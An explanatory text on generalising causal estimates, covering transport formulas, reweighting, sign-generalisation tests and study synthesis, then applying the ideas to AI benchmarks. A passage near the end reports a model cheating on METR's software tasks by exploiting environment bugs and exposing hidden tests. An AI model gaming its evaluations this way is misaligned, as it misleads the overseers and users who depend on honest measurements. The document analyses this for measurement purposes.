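Compliers are the households that attend if invited and not otherwise. A government planning to make attendance compulsory needs to know what the meetings would do for the 60 per cent who stayed at home, perhaps because they expected nothing from them. The trial's results are consistent with an average effect across all households of 0.25 if the meetings helped those who stayed at home as much as they helped compliers, 0.10 if they did nothing for them, and 0.07 if compulsion annoyed them enough to lower their trust by 0.05.

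Instrumental variables rely on the same division, but something other than an experimenter's invitation moves people in or out of treatment. A researcher might use distance to the meeting hall, if distance affects trust only through attendance. Her compliers are the households that go because the hall is close. Text-message reminders would bring in different households, such as forgetful ones. Two sound studies of the same meetings in the same district could therefore produce different estimates.

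Other designs also narrow the population. If an agency funds every village that scores below 50 on a wealth index, a researcher can compare villages just below the line with villages just above it. This method, regression discontinuity, estimates the effect for villages near 50, which may differ from the effect for the poorest villages. A synthetic control compares one treated place with a weighted mixture of untreated places, and estimates the effect only for the treated place.

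Attrition can change the population that a study's results describe, even when the comparison between treated and untreated groups remains fair. Suppose that young people make up 30 per cent of a study's villagers, and that the programme raises trust by 0.05 among them and by 0.20 among everyone else. The average effect is 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.20 = 0.155. If all the young people then move away, from treated and untreated villages alike, the two groups remain comparable, but the study gives an effect of 0.20, which is correct only for those who stayed.

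Observational researchers have a less obvious version of this problem. Findley and colleagues cite work by Aronow and Samii showing that linear regression can give some units much more weight than others, so a regression on every country in Africa need not represent Africa. With a separate control for each group, regression weights a group by its size multiplied by *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of the group that received the treatment. Suppose two groups of countries are equally large. Half of the first received aid and the effect there was 0.10. Only a tenth of the other did, and the effect there was 0.30. The average effect is 0.20, but the regression gives

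(0.25 × 0.10 + 0.09 × 0.30) ÷ (0.25 + 0.09) = 0.15

The data include every country, but those where aid was more evenly spread count for nearly three times as much. Aronow and Samii also show how to reweight the data to recover the average.

According to Findley and colleagues, authors rarely restate the scope of their claims after such changes. Some techniques can generalise these narrower estimates back to a wider population, but they usually need stronger assumptions than the original causal inference did.

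### The transport formula

When a sample differs from its target in ways that researchers have recorded, they can adjust for the difference. The Florida turnout example did this for one characteristic, competitiveness. The general rule is known as the transport formula and is due to Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim. In their notation, with *do*(*t*) meaning that somebody sets the treatment to *t* and an asterisk marking the target population,

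*P*\*(*y* | *do*(*t*)) = Σₓ *P*(*y* | *do*(*t*), *x*) *P*\*(*x*)

In words, take the distribution of outcomes that the experiment found among people with characteristics *x*, and average over all values of *x* using their shares in the target. Egami and Hartman prove a version for average effects:

target effect = Σₓ [average outcome of treated people with *x* − average outcome of untreated people with *x*] × share of the target with *x*

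Both averages in the brackets come from the experiment. Only the shares come from the target population, so a census or survey can supply them, and nobody in that population needs to have received the treatment. In Egami and Hartman's version, *x* can include features of the context as well as of the people.

The formula is valid only if the study and target populations overlap and the treatment does not affect the characteristics used for adjustment. If a researcher adjusted for how often people attend meetings, and the programme itself raised attendance, she'd be comparing people the programme had already changed with people it hadn't reached.

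Pearl and Bareinboim derive such formulas from causal diagrams, in which arrows link causes to effects and markers show where two populations may differ. For some diagrams no formula exists, which is useful to know before collecting data. Findley and colleagues admire the approach but point out that it depends on having the right diagram, which the researcher has to justify from knowledge of the subject.

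### Three ways to calculate it

Suppose 100 communities volunteer for a trial of the council programme, and researchers assign half of the towns and half of the villages to receive it. Most of the volunteers are towns, but most communities in the country are villages.

| | Towns | Villages |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the trial | 80% | 20% |
| Share of the country | 30% | 70% |
| Average trust with the programme | 0.60 | 0.70 |
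| Average trust without it | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Effect | 0.10 | 0.30 |

The average effect in the trial is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.14. With the country's shares, the transport formula gives 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.7 × 0.30 = 0.24. The calculation is easy because there is only one characteristic, with two values. With age, sex, religion, ideology and party, most combinations would contain nobody, so researchers use one of three kinds of estimator instead.

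A weighting estimator makes the sample resemble the target population. Each community's weight is its type's share of the country divided by that type's share of the trial, so a town gets 0.30 ÷ 0.80 = 0.375 and a village gets 0.70 ÷ 0.20 = 3.5. Weighted average trust is 0.67 with the programme and 0.43 without it, a difference of 0.24. With many characteristics, a researcher estimates each unit's probability of being in the study and weights by the inverse of that probability. Weighting reduces precision here because 20 villages carry 70 per cent of the weight. By the usual approximation, the 100 communities give only about as much precision as 39 equally weighted ones.

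Outcome-based estimators model the outcome instead of reweighting the sample. The researcher fits one model of trust among treated communities and another among untreated communities. She then uses both to predict trust in every community in the country and averages the difference between the predictions. The models can be ordinary regressions or flexible machine-learning methods. If they fit, the estimate is again 0.67 − 0.43 = 0.24. But the models will also produce predictions for kinds of community that the study never included, and the output may look normal. This problem is easier to notice with a weighting estimator, because calculating weights for those communities would mean dividing by zero.

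Doubly robust estimators combine the two. They start from the outcome model's predictions and add a weighted average of its errors. Suppose that the researcher forgets to distinguish towns from villages, so her model predicts trust of 0.62 in every treated community and 0.48 in every untreated one, a difference of 0.14. Among treated communities, the prediction is 0.02 too high in towns and 0.08 too low in villages. With the country's weights, the average correction is 0.3 × (−0.02) + 0.7 × 0.08 = 0.05. Among untreated communities it is −0.05. So

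0.14 + 0.05 − (−0.05) = 0.24

The weights have corrected for a bad model. A correct model can also make up for bad weights, because its errors average zero among towns and among villages, and so still average zero however the two groups are weighted. Egami and Hartman generally recommend doubly robust estimators, which offer both protections, because researchers seldom know which of their models to trust.

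### The assumption they share

All three estimators rely on the condition for populations set out earlier. Among people or places with the same measured characteristics, being in the study must be unrelated to the size of the effect.

Double robustness offers no protection here. It guards against modelling the measured characteristics badly, and is no help with one that nobody measured.

Suppose the villages that volunteered had unusually energetic leaders, so the programme raises trust by 0.30 there but by only 0.15 in the country's villages as a whole. The true effect for the country is then 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.7 × 0.15 = 0.135, but all three estimators still give 0.24. The data can't reveal the error, because the trial contains no ordinary villages and the census doesn't record what the programme would do in them. The adjustment also made the estimate worse. The raw figure of 0.14 was almost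 exactly right by luck, because the trial had too few villages, which offset the unusually large effect in the ones it included.

Findley and colleagues instead write that weighting methods usually require sample selection to be independent of treatment assignment, given the observed covariates. Taken literally, this is the wrong condition. Selection has to be unrelated to the *effect* of the treatment, and assigning the treatment at random does not ensure that. In the example, the researchers drew lots after the communities had volunteered, so whether a community entered the trial could not have depended on whether it later received the programme. Findley and colleagues' condition therefore holds, but the estimate is still nearly twice the true value. A reader who checked only that condition could pass almost any randomised trial, including one whose volunteers were nothing like the target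 population.

A partial check is sometimes possible. Hartman, Grieve and colleagues, in *From SATE to PATT*, recommend relying on stronger assumptions than the problem requires, because these can have consequences that data can contradict. For example, a researcher might assume that similar communities have the same average level of trust inside and outside the trial, as well as the same effect. If a national survey then finds that trust averages 0.55 in ordinary villages, compared with 0.40 in the trial's untreated villages, she knows that the volunteers were unusual. A match would be reassuring but not conclusive, because villages that start from the same level of trust can still respond differently.

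Adjustment changes little when effects are similar for everyone, as Coppock and colleagues mostly found across subgroups in 27 pairs of original and repeated survey experiments. It helps most when effects vary a lot with recorded characteristics, but it is then hard to be confident that they don't also vary with unrecorded ones.

### How wrong the assumption would have to be

The data cannot confirm the assumption, but a researcher can calculate how wrong it would have to be to change her conclusion. Suppose the council programme is worth its cost if it raises trust by more than 0.20 on average. With an effect of 0.10, towns contribute 0.03 to that average, so the effect in the country's villages must exceed (0.20 − 0.03) ÷ 0.70, or about 0.24. The effect in the volunteer villages was 0.30. The case for the programme therefore fails if ordinary villages respond about a fifth less strongly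 than the volunteers did, and the volunteer villages' energetic leaders could easily account for a difference of that size.

Andrews and Oster, in *A Simple Approximation for Evaluating External Validity Bias*, offer a way to do this when there are many characteristics. The approximation relates the total bias to the part that comes from measured characteristics:

total bias ≈ Φ × bias from measured characteristics

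Φ depends on how strongly differences in the treatment's effect influence who ends up in the study. If measured characteristics fully explain the link between taking part and benefiting, Φ is 1 and reweighting is enough. If people also volunteer because of something they know and the researcher doesn't, Φ can be larger. In one experiment, a Chinese firm asked workers to volunteer to work from home, and researchers randomly assigned the eligible volunteers. Workers presumably knew whether they had a quiet room and whether they'd be tempted to go back to bed.

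In the council example, adjusting for towns and villages raises the estimate by 0.10, from 0.14 to 0.24, so the effect for the country is about 0.14 + 0.10Φ. It exceeds 0.20 if Φ is greater than 0.6. The true effect is 0.135, which corresponds to a Φ of −0.05. The measured difference made the trial's figure too low, and the unmeasured one, the energetic leaders, made it too high by slightly more. A researcher who thinks that unmeasured differences push in the same direction as measured ones would put Φ at 1 or more and wrongly conclude that the programme is worthwhile. The method makes the judgement about Φ explicit, but researchers still have to make that judgement themselves and can easily consider only values with the wrong sign.

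A related approach needs no data on a target. Spini, in *A Simple Measure of Robustness for External Validity under Covariate Shifts*, calculates the smallest change in the mix of measured characteristics that would overturn a claim. The claim that councils raise trust by more than 0.12 holds in the trial but would fail anywhere with more than 90 per cent towns, since 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.12. The claim that councils raise trust at all holds for any mix, because both effects are positive. Egami's R package *exr*, based on a paper by Devaux and Egami, also estimates how robust an experiment is to external validity bias, and is meant for cases where data on the target are hard to get.

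These tools test for different problems, and a researcher can easily test for the wrong one. Spini's measure keeps the effects in towns and villages fixed and varies only their shares, so it would not have detected the energetic leaders. As its title indicates, the 2026 paper *Omitted-Variable Sensitivity Analysis for Generalizing Randomized Trials* deals with characteristics left out of the analysis.

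### From Miami voters to Florida adults

Egami and Hartman applied the three kinds of estimator to the Miami-Dade canvassing experiment reported in *Durably reducing transphobia* (Broockman and Kalla, 2016). Their target population was all adults in Florida, whom they described using a large national election survey from 2016. They adjusted for age, sex, race or ethnicity, ideology, religiosity and party, the only variables in both datasets. They capped the weights at 10 so that a few unusual people would not dominate the result.

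The outcome was an index of attitudes towards transgender people, measured three days, three weeks, six weeks and three months after the conversation and expressed in standard deviations of the control group. At all four dates, the weighting, outcome-based and doubly robust estimators gave estimates for Florida close to those for the sample. The original study had found that the effect varied little between different kinds of people, which explains why reweighting them changed the estimates so little. None of the estimators could adjust for an unmeasured trait such as curiosity, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems that the result generalises to Florida.

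The standard errors did grow. This matters to someone deciding whether to pay for canvassing across Florida, because it makes the net benefit more uncertain. If a one-unit change in the index is worth *b* to her, the standard error of the benefit is *b* times the standard error of the effect.

Apart from the change of population, the result might also depend on who did the canvassing. About a quarter of the canvassers identified as transgender, a proportion that few other organisations could match. Egami and Hartman found positive effects for transgender and non-transgender canvassers separately, so the result does not seem to depend on that unusual team. Another check was whether the effect lasted after hostile advertising, which often accompanies a public vote on anti-discrimination laws. In the six-week survey, Broockman and Kalla asked participants about the local anti-discrimination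 law, showed them a real attack advertisement and asked again. They asked once more at three months. In the unweighted sample, canvassing raised support for the law at all three measurements, and each effect was statistically significant. After Egami and Hartman weighted the sample to match everyone on the Miami-Dade voter list, the three estimates were still positive but none was significant.

Broockman and Kalla had found significant effects at each of these measurements, using one-tailed tests and estimating effects among compliers, the people who opened the door and talked. Egami and Hartman estimated the effect of assigning someone to the canvassing, so part of the disagreement is about which people each estimate describes. On the present evidence, the experiment supports a wide claim about attitudes and a much narrower one about whether support for a law would withstand a hostile campaign.

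### Claiming only the direction

Researchers often cannot defend the assumptions needed to predict the size of an effect elsewhere, and many theories predict only its direction. Egami and Hartman propose a sign-generalisation test for these cases. It uses variations that researchers deliberately build into a study, such as several outcomes, versions of the treatment or countries.

The test replaces the assumption about measured characteristics with a range assumption, which is that the effect in the target lies between the smallest and largest effects under study. Under this assumption, if all the studied effects are positive, the target effect must be positive too. For example, a researcher studying trust between neighbours might measure it in a survey, where she expects a large effect, and in a game played for money, where she expects a small one, and hope that the effect in daily life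 falls between them.

Requiring every estimate to be statistically significant is strict, so the test also counts how many effects have the predicted sign. Put the *K* one-sided *p*-values in order from smallest to largest, *p*₍₁₎ to *p*₍*K*₎. The corrected *p*-value for the claim that at least one effect has the predicted sign is *K* × *p*₍₁₎. For at least *r* effects, it is the larger of (*K* − *r* + 1) × *p*₍*r*₎ and the corrected value for *r* − 1. Egami and Hartman's example has three outcomes with *p*-values of 0.01, 0.04 and 0.06:

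- at least one: 3 × 0.01 = 0.03
- at least two: 2 × 0.04 = 0.08
- all three: 1 × 0.06 = 0.06, raised to 0.08 because the previous value was higher

At the 5 per cent level, the researcher can claim one effect out of three. This correction is valid however the outcomes are related. If the three *p*-values came from separate experiments in different countries, they would be independent, and she could use R. A. Fisher's less cautious method. The same numbers would then give about 0.002, 0.017 and 0.06, so she could claim two effects.

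Egami and Hartman reanalysed two studies. Bisgaard (2019) ran four survey experiments in the United States and Denmark on whether people credit the government for good economic news. The theory was that supporters of the governing party would give more credit and opposition supporters less. Among opposition supporters, 11 of 12 estimates passed the test, but only 8 of 12 did among government supporters, and most of the failures came from Denmark. Young (2019) studied fear among opposition supporters in Zimbabwe, using two ways of inducing it and 13 measures of willingness to dissent, such as choosing a wristband with a pro-democracy slogan. All 26 estimates passed, and Egami and Hartman concluded that fear reduced dissent. They limited this conclusion to low-risk dissent, because the effect on a very dangerous act might lie outside the range of effects Young measured.

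The range assumption guarantees the sign of the effect in the target only if *every* effect in the study has that sign, so a count such as 11 out of 12 is not enough. The target could resemble the one place where the effect might be zero or go the other way. A high count is a reason to expect the predicted direction in most places, but a researcher with a particular target still has to ask which of the twelve it is most like.

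### Combining studies

Accumulating studies does not necessarily establish external validity. The best case for thinking it does is the Metaketa Initiative's coordinated trials, because their organisers planned them to be comparable. In the first round, local partners gave voters objective, non-partisan information about politicians' performance, privately and within two months of an election. Two of the six studies took place in Uganda, and the others in Benin, Brazil, Burkina Faso and Mexico. The organisers expected good news to raise turnout and support for a politician, and bad news to lower both.

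On average, the information had neither effect. Egami and Hartman count 24 estimates (six studies, good and bad news, vote choice and turnout), of which one was statistically significant, about what chance alone would produce at the 5 per cent level. Their sign-generalisation test could not rule out that the information had the predicted effect in none of the studies.

The claim that the *absence* of an effect generalises needs its own test, because a wide confidence interval around zero may still include a useful effect. To show that information has no useful effect, a study would have to state the smallest effect that matters and show that the estimates exclude it. The organisers did not specify such a hypothesis in advance, so Egami and Hartman treat the claim as an after-the-fact interpretation.

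Studies are usually uncoordinated, so a reviewer has to combine what exists. One common tool is a Bayesian hierarchical model, which treats the true effect in each study as a draw from a shared distribution and estimates both the average and the spread. The spread matters more to someone planning a new programme. If effects average 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.08, then 95 per cent of places have effects between about −0.06 and 0.26, and further studies that estimate the average more precisely will not narrow this range. A government that adopted the programme expecting an effect of 0.10 could get no benefit.

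Findley and colleagues report that Vivalt (2020) used models of this kind on many randomised trials and found some evidence that their estimates generalise. They doubt that this settles much, since the method cannot correct for how the sites came to be studied or for treatments and outcomes that do not match the concept of interest. This is a strong objection, because a prediction for a new site depends on the assumption that the site comes from the same distribution as the old ones, and that assumption had failed for Allcott's ten energy trials.

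The council example shows why more studies of the same kind would not help. Let *u* be the share of towns in a region, and suppose that the effect there is 0.30 − 0.20*u*. Ten trials in regions where *u* is 0.8 will average about 0.14, and a hundred will average about the same with a smaller margin of error. Both sets of results are equally consistent with an effect of 0.14 everywhere. A single trial in a region where *u* is 0.2 would distinguish the two possibilities, because the effect there would be 0.26 if it varied with *u* and 0.14 if it were constant.

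This is what Findley and colleagues mean by synthesis guided by theory. Without a theory that the share of towns might matter, no one would look for a region with few of them. Findley and colleagues would like some random selection of sites and wide coverage of M-STOUT, but they find that even the best coordinated projects fall short. The Metaketa round on voter information and a six-country evaluation of support for very poor households each used a common treatment across its sites and studied individuals in the field, but the countries, and the sites within them, covered very little of the possible variation.

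A synthesis can accommodate only so much variation between studies. Slough and Tyson argue that combining studies rests on "uniting principles", the assumptions that make their results commensurable, and that researchers rarely state them. Trials of textbooks, tutoring and school meals can be averaged, but without a common mechanism it is hard to say what the average estimates. The Metaketa trials avoided this problem by using a common treatment. However, every study gave voters the information in private, so the results do not show what would happen if voters heard it together at a public meeting, where each would know that the others had heard it too.

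## What an AI evaluation samples, and what model links its score to a capability

Companies and researchers usually test an AI model on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. Suppose a model solves 70 per cent of the tasks in a programming benchmark. A firm considering the model wants to know how well it will do on the firm's own problems, so the firm is in much the same position as the hospital director who read about Montreal. But the score measures how often the model succeeded, with no comparison to what would have happened otherwise, so it is not an effect. To apply the three criteria, we first need a counterpart for each dimension of M-STOUT.

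### The six dimensions in an AI test

| Dimension | Counterpart in an AI evaluation | How test and target might differ |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanisms | The capability that supposedly explains the score | The model remembers answers in the test but has to work them out in use |
| Settings | The test environment | A sealed copy of some code, or a firm's live system |
| Treatments | The model, its harness and its budget | A basic memory in the test, a better one in the product |
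| Outcomes | The scoring rule | Code that passes automatic checks, or code that colleagues accept |
| Units | Tasks, or users in a trial of people | Competition problems, or everyday ones |
| Time | The model version and the test date | A version tested in June, or its replacement in December |

The harness is the software around an AI model during a test, including its prompts, tools, memory and limits. It is easy to confuse with the test environment, which is what the model acts on, such as a game or a copy of some code. A new version of a model could count as a change of treatment or of time, but as with Guinea in the Liberian example, noticing the difference matters more than how it is labelled.

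Research on benchmarks supports some of these pairings. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent a phenomenon. In one well-known benchmark, the task is to answer school mathematics problems, the metric is an exact match with the right answer, and the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning. The paper also treats a benchmark's items as a sample from a much larger set of possible items. Tasks therefore correspond to units, the scoring rule to the outcome and, more loosely, the capability to the mechanism. The pairings for treatments, settings and time extend Findley and colleagues' list by analogy.

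The units sampled can be models as well as tasks, even when no people take part. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, compare a benchmark to a psychological test, with its items as the questions and the models as the test takers. Someone who wants to know what language models in general can do has a sample of each, and may have far fewer models than tasks.

### Levels, rankings and effects

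Readers draw conclusions from AI evaluations about levels, rankings and effects. A level is how well a model does, such as solving 70 per cent of tasks. A ranking is whether model A does better than model B. An effect is what access to a model changes, such as programmers finishing more tasks when they have it. An unrepresentative set of tasks can invalidate conclusions about levels and rankings without undermining those about effects.

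For example, suppose 90 per cent of the tasks in a test are easy, but only 30 per cent of the tasks in the target population are.

| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Average in the test | Average in the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A alone | 90% | 30% | 84% | 48% |
| Model B alone | 80% | 50% | 77% | 59% |
| Programmers without AI | 85% | 35% | 80% | 50% |
| Programmers with model A | 95% | 45% | 90% | 60% |

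Model A's score falls from 84 to 48 per cent. The ranking of A and B reverses, because A is better at easy tasks and B at hard ones. But access to A raises the programmers' success rate by 10 percentage points in both places. Hard tasks lower the success rate by the same amount with and without the model, so the difference between the two rates stays the same.

A level has no such subtraction. Its error has the same form as sample selection bias, with success rates in place of effects:

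error in the level = (1 − *w*)(success rate on tasks in the test − success rate on tasks left out)

where *w* is the share of the target's tasks that the test includes. Knowing that the model helps everyone equally is of no use here, because the formula contains only success rates and no effects. A ranking is in between, because it is also a comparison, and it survives if A's lead has the same sign on every kind of task, however much the size varies.

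This limits what AI researchers can conclude from the survey experiments that gave similar results with convenience samples and national ones. Those experiments compared effects, so they give no reason to trust a success rate from a convenient set of questions. Assuming the same effect in different populations is also a strong assumption, and sometimes it can't be true. If programmers already finish 95 per cent of tasks, no model can raise that by 10 percentage points.

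### Two harnesses on the same day

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. The score depends on how much the player completes and how few actions it needs. In September 2026, ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another.

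With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes that it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI built for its own model. It preserves the model's reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. The two headline scores also differ in how much reasoning effort ARC Prize allowed, so the clean comparison is within a column of this table:

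| Reasoning effort | None | Low | Medium | High | Extra high | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard harness | 35.2% | 17.5% | 38.6% | 54.8% | 59.3% | 62.7% |
| Provider Adapter | 96.7% | 98.0% | 98.4% | 99.9% | 98.4% | 98.6% |

At maximum effort, changing the harness adds 35.9 points, and at high effort it adds 45.1. The model, the games and the date are the same, so this is close to an experiment on the harness. Effort and harness also interact, as the year and the measure of trust did in Liberia. Starting from the Standard harness with no reasoning effort, the score with the Provider Adapter at maximum effort is

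98.6 = 35.2 + 61.5 for the harness alone + 27.5 for the effort alone − 25.6 for the interaction

The 100 per cent ceiling on scores explains part of the interaction. Still, someone who tested effort only with the Standard harness would conclude that it matters a great deal, when it hardly matters with the Provider Adapter.

The right figure depends on how the model will be used, so neither is the true level. For a firm that will use Astra with OpenAI's own memory features, the Provider Adapter row applies, and the Standard score at maximum effort has a variable selection bias of −35.9 points. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies through one minimal interface, and now reports both scores.

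Readers misjudged the ranking because it compared scores from different harnesses. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many outlets, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Only Sol's figure came from the Standard harness. When both models use that harness, Astra still leads, but by 55 points instead of 92.

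Sol might also have done better with another harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) describes running Sol with retained reasoning and compressed conversations. Sol solved all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. This is a company's account of its own product, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra make a large effect of this kind believable.

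ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who completed it. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than this baseline on 96 per cent of levels. The baseline excludes people who did not finish the level, so the result does not compare Astra with the median of everyone tested. If slower players tended to give up, the baseline is harder to beat than one that included everyone, which makes Astra's result more impressive.

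### Three scores from one set of runs

The scoring rule can matter even more than the harness. METR, which evaluates advanced AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long aской skilled human would need for the tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate. METR (2026) tried to find this length for software tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol completes half the time, but the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task forbids, to improve a score. For example, Sol's intermediate submissions included code that exposed the hidden tests it had to pass.

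| How METR counted cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Each rule changes the estimand. Counting cheating as failure estimates how often Sol finishes a task legitimately when it is free to cheat, which a firm paying for software would want to know. Counting it as success estimates how often Sol gets a passing mark by any means, which could interest someone worried about how well it breaks through restrictions. Leaving the attempts out estimates how often Sol succeeds among the attempts in which it did not cheat. As in the village study whose young people moved away, the remaining sample represents a different population. METR also lost all its data on several long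 tasks that would have been the most informative.

People usually take capability to mean what Sol could do if it tried honestly every time, and none of these is quite that. If METR caught all the cheating, the usual rule of counting cheats as failures gives a lower bound, because Sol could have solved some of the tasks it cheated on fairly. Counting every cheat as a success gives an upper bound, but the range between the two is too wide to be useful.

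Sol's ranking also depends on the rule. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, both from the rival company Anthropic. At 270 hours, Sol would be far ahead of both. METR believes that the prompts in the harness and the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, so changing the treatment could change how much the choice of outcome matters.

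METR considers none of the three figures robust. It used other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models. That was reasonable, though OpenAI supplied those scores and had to approve the publication. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result of the review.

### What a claim about capability has to assume

A capability is supposed to explain an AI result and indicate where else to expect it, as women's empowerment did for the Liberian result. Many capability claims do neither. For example, saying that a model solves algebra problems because it is good at algebra only restates its score. A capability claim becomes useful when it implies how the model will perform on tasks outside the test, including some it should fail.

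*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes claims about a criterion, which researchers can measure directly, from claims about a construct, which they cannot. Accuracy on questions from a linear algebra textbook is a criterion, and mathematical reasoning is a construct. Suppose that a model solves 15 of 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school pupils. From this result, one reader concludes that the model can also answer the textbook questions, and another that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert. The second conclusion needs much more evidence, because human reasoning includes common sense and adaptability, and Olympiad problems reveal little about either.

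Salaudeen and colleagues want each reader to settle whether the claim concerns a criterion or a construct, whether it concerns the property that was measured or another one, and whether the argument relies on a construct as an intermediate step. The reader with the textbook can show that models with high Olympiad scores also tend to do well on textbook questions. Or she can argue that the Olympiad measures mathematical reasoning and that mathematical reasoning is what the textbook requires, in which case both claims must be true.

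The correlation was measured only in existing models and may not hold for later ones, so arguing from it is less safe than it looks, even though it avoids any theory of reasoning. If a company trains its next model heavily on Olympiad problems, the score may rise while the textbook answers stay the same, and the old correlation would not reveal this. Salaudeen and colleagues themselves raise this danger, which they call "teaching to the test". To know whether the correlation will last, the reader needs some idea of the mechanism behind it.

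They also object to discarding a benchmark because it fails to measure a broad capability. Accuracy on olympiad problems may be good evidence of skill at textbook algebra even if it is poor evidence of general reasoning. Such distinctions have legal consequences because Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for deciding which models pose systemic risk, and companies with models in that class have more obligations.

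Freiesleben and Zezulka put the same thought as a piece of logic:

*M*(*F*) ∧ *A* → *I*

*M*(*F*) is the measured performance of a set of models *F*, *A* is a set of further assumptions, and *I* is the inference. The score and the assumptions together have to entail the conclusion, as in Esterling and colleagues' account of the jury postcards. Even the most modest inference, from the average error on the benchmark to the expected error on new items of the same kind, needs three assumptions:

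1. The evaluation data are independent of the model, so nobody used them to train it.
2. The items are independent draws from one fixed distribution, and the new items come from that distribution too.
3. There are enough items for the average to be a good approximation.

Freiesleben and Zezulka call these conditions of internal validity. Campbell used that term for claims about cause and effect, which these conditions don't involve. In Findley and colleagues' terms, the step from a sample of items to the distribution they came from is a question of generalisability.

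Bolder conclusions need other kinds of assumptions, which depend on the conclusion. Engineers have used ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs, to measure progress in image classification. This assumes that its categories represent the task and that its results agree with those of other reasonable tests of the task. A government could use WeatherBench, which compares weather forecasts, to choose a forecasting system only if a better score leads to better decisions. A forecast with a small average error may still miss storms.

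The remaining example is the Fragile Families Challenge, in which researchers tried to predict events in young people's lives and every model did badly. Some wondered whether lives are unpredictable, but Freiesleben and Zezulka reply that one must first rule out other explanations, such as too small a sample or important facts that nobody recorded. Similarly, a reader had to rule out the harness before concluding from Sol's score of 7.8 per cent that it could not learn unfamiliar games. OpenAI's experiment suggests that the harness was a large part of the reason for the low score.

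When the evidence for an assumption is weak, Freiesleben and Zezulka recommend narrowing the conclusion until the remaining assumptions are defensible. As with the lentils in rural India, a useful conclusion falls between the particular and the general. Readers who learn that "the model solves self-contained algebra problems that have short, checkable answers" know which features to look for in their own problems. They can't apply "the model solved these 20 problems" to any others, and almost any result would fit "the model can reason".

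### How benchmark designers handle this

The people who build benchmarks could supply much of the missing argument. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts examine 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. The phenomenon the benchmark was meant to measure was defined in 78.2 per cent of the articles, but nearly half of the definitions were of contested concepts, such as harmlessness. Only 53.4 per cent of the articles presented any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to.

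Task sampling was weaker. Only 17.1 per cent of the benchmarks used random sampling for any of their items, while 12.3 per cent relied entirely on readily available datasets and a further 27.0 per cent relied on them in part. Such datasets can be unrepresentative in ways that are easy to miss. For example, questions from a mathematics exam that forbids calculators use numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic manageable, so a model's success on them is a poor guide to how it handles larger numbers. Only 16.0 per cent of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so in most of them a reader could not tell whether a ranking reflected a real difference or chance.

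A benchmark can also require skills unrelated to its subject. About a fifth of the benchmarks in the review required answers in a particular format, so a correct answer in the wrong format scores zero. Bean and colleagues recommend testing such skills separately.

These percentages are approximate. When a second expert reviewed 46 of the articles, agreement on the categories was only moderate (a kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but the gaps are large enough that some miscoding would not erase them. The review also ends in 2024, so it misses many of the long, interactive tests now in use.

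### Task length as an organising model

The time horizon is an attempt to connect benchmark scores with ability. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* because the practical meaning of those scores was unclear. They timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks to express a model's ability in hours of human work. This measure replaces a percentage on one test with a figure that people can compare across tests of very different difficulty.

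The measure comes with an explanation. In METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the organisation suggests that AI agents seem to fail less from lacking the skill for any single step than from having to string many steps together. It found that the time human experts needed strongly predicted whether a model would succeed. A simple version of this idea gives the model a constant risk of a fatal mistake in each minute of human work. If *h* is the 50 per cent horizon, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is then

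*P*(*t*) = 0.5^(*t*/*h*)

and the 80 per cent horizon is about 0.32*h*. A model that succeeds half the time at 10 hours would succeed 80 per cent of the time at a little over three.

By the standards of model utility, this is a real advance on a bare score because it states a principle and makes predictions that could fail. It assumes that tasks that take people longer are also harder for the model. It also assumes that tasks that take people equally long are, on average, about equally hard for the model in the test and in the target, whatever they involve, and that the people whose time sets the scale resemble those whose work we want to predict.

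The assumption about equal length is the most doubtful, because length may not mean the same thing in different kinds of work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, the update added much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones. Horizons kept growing exponentially for some capabilities, but models were weaker on tasks that required judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

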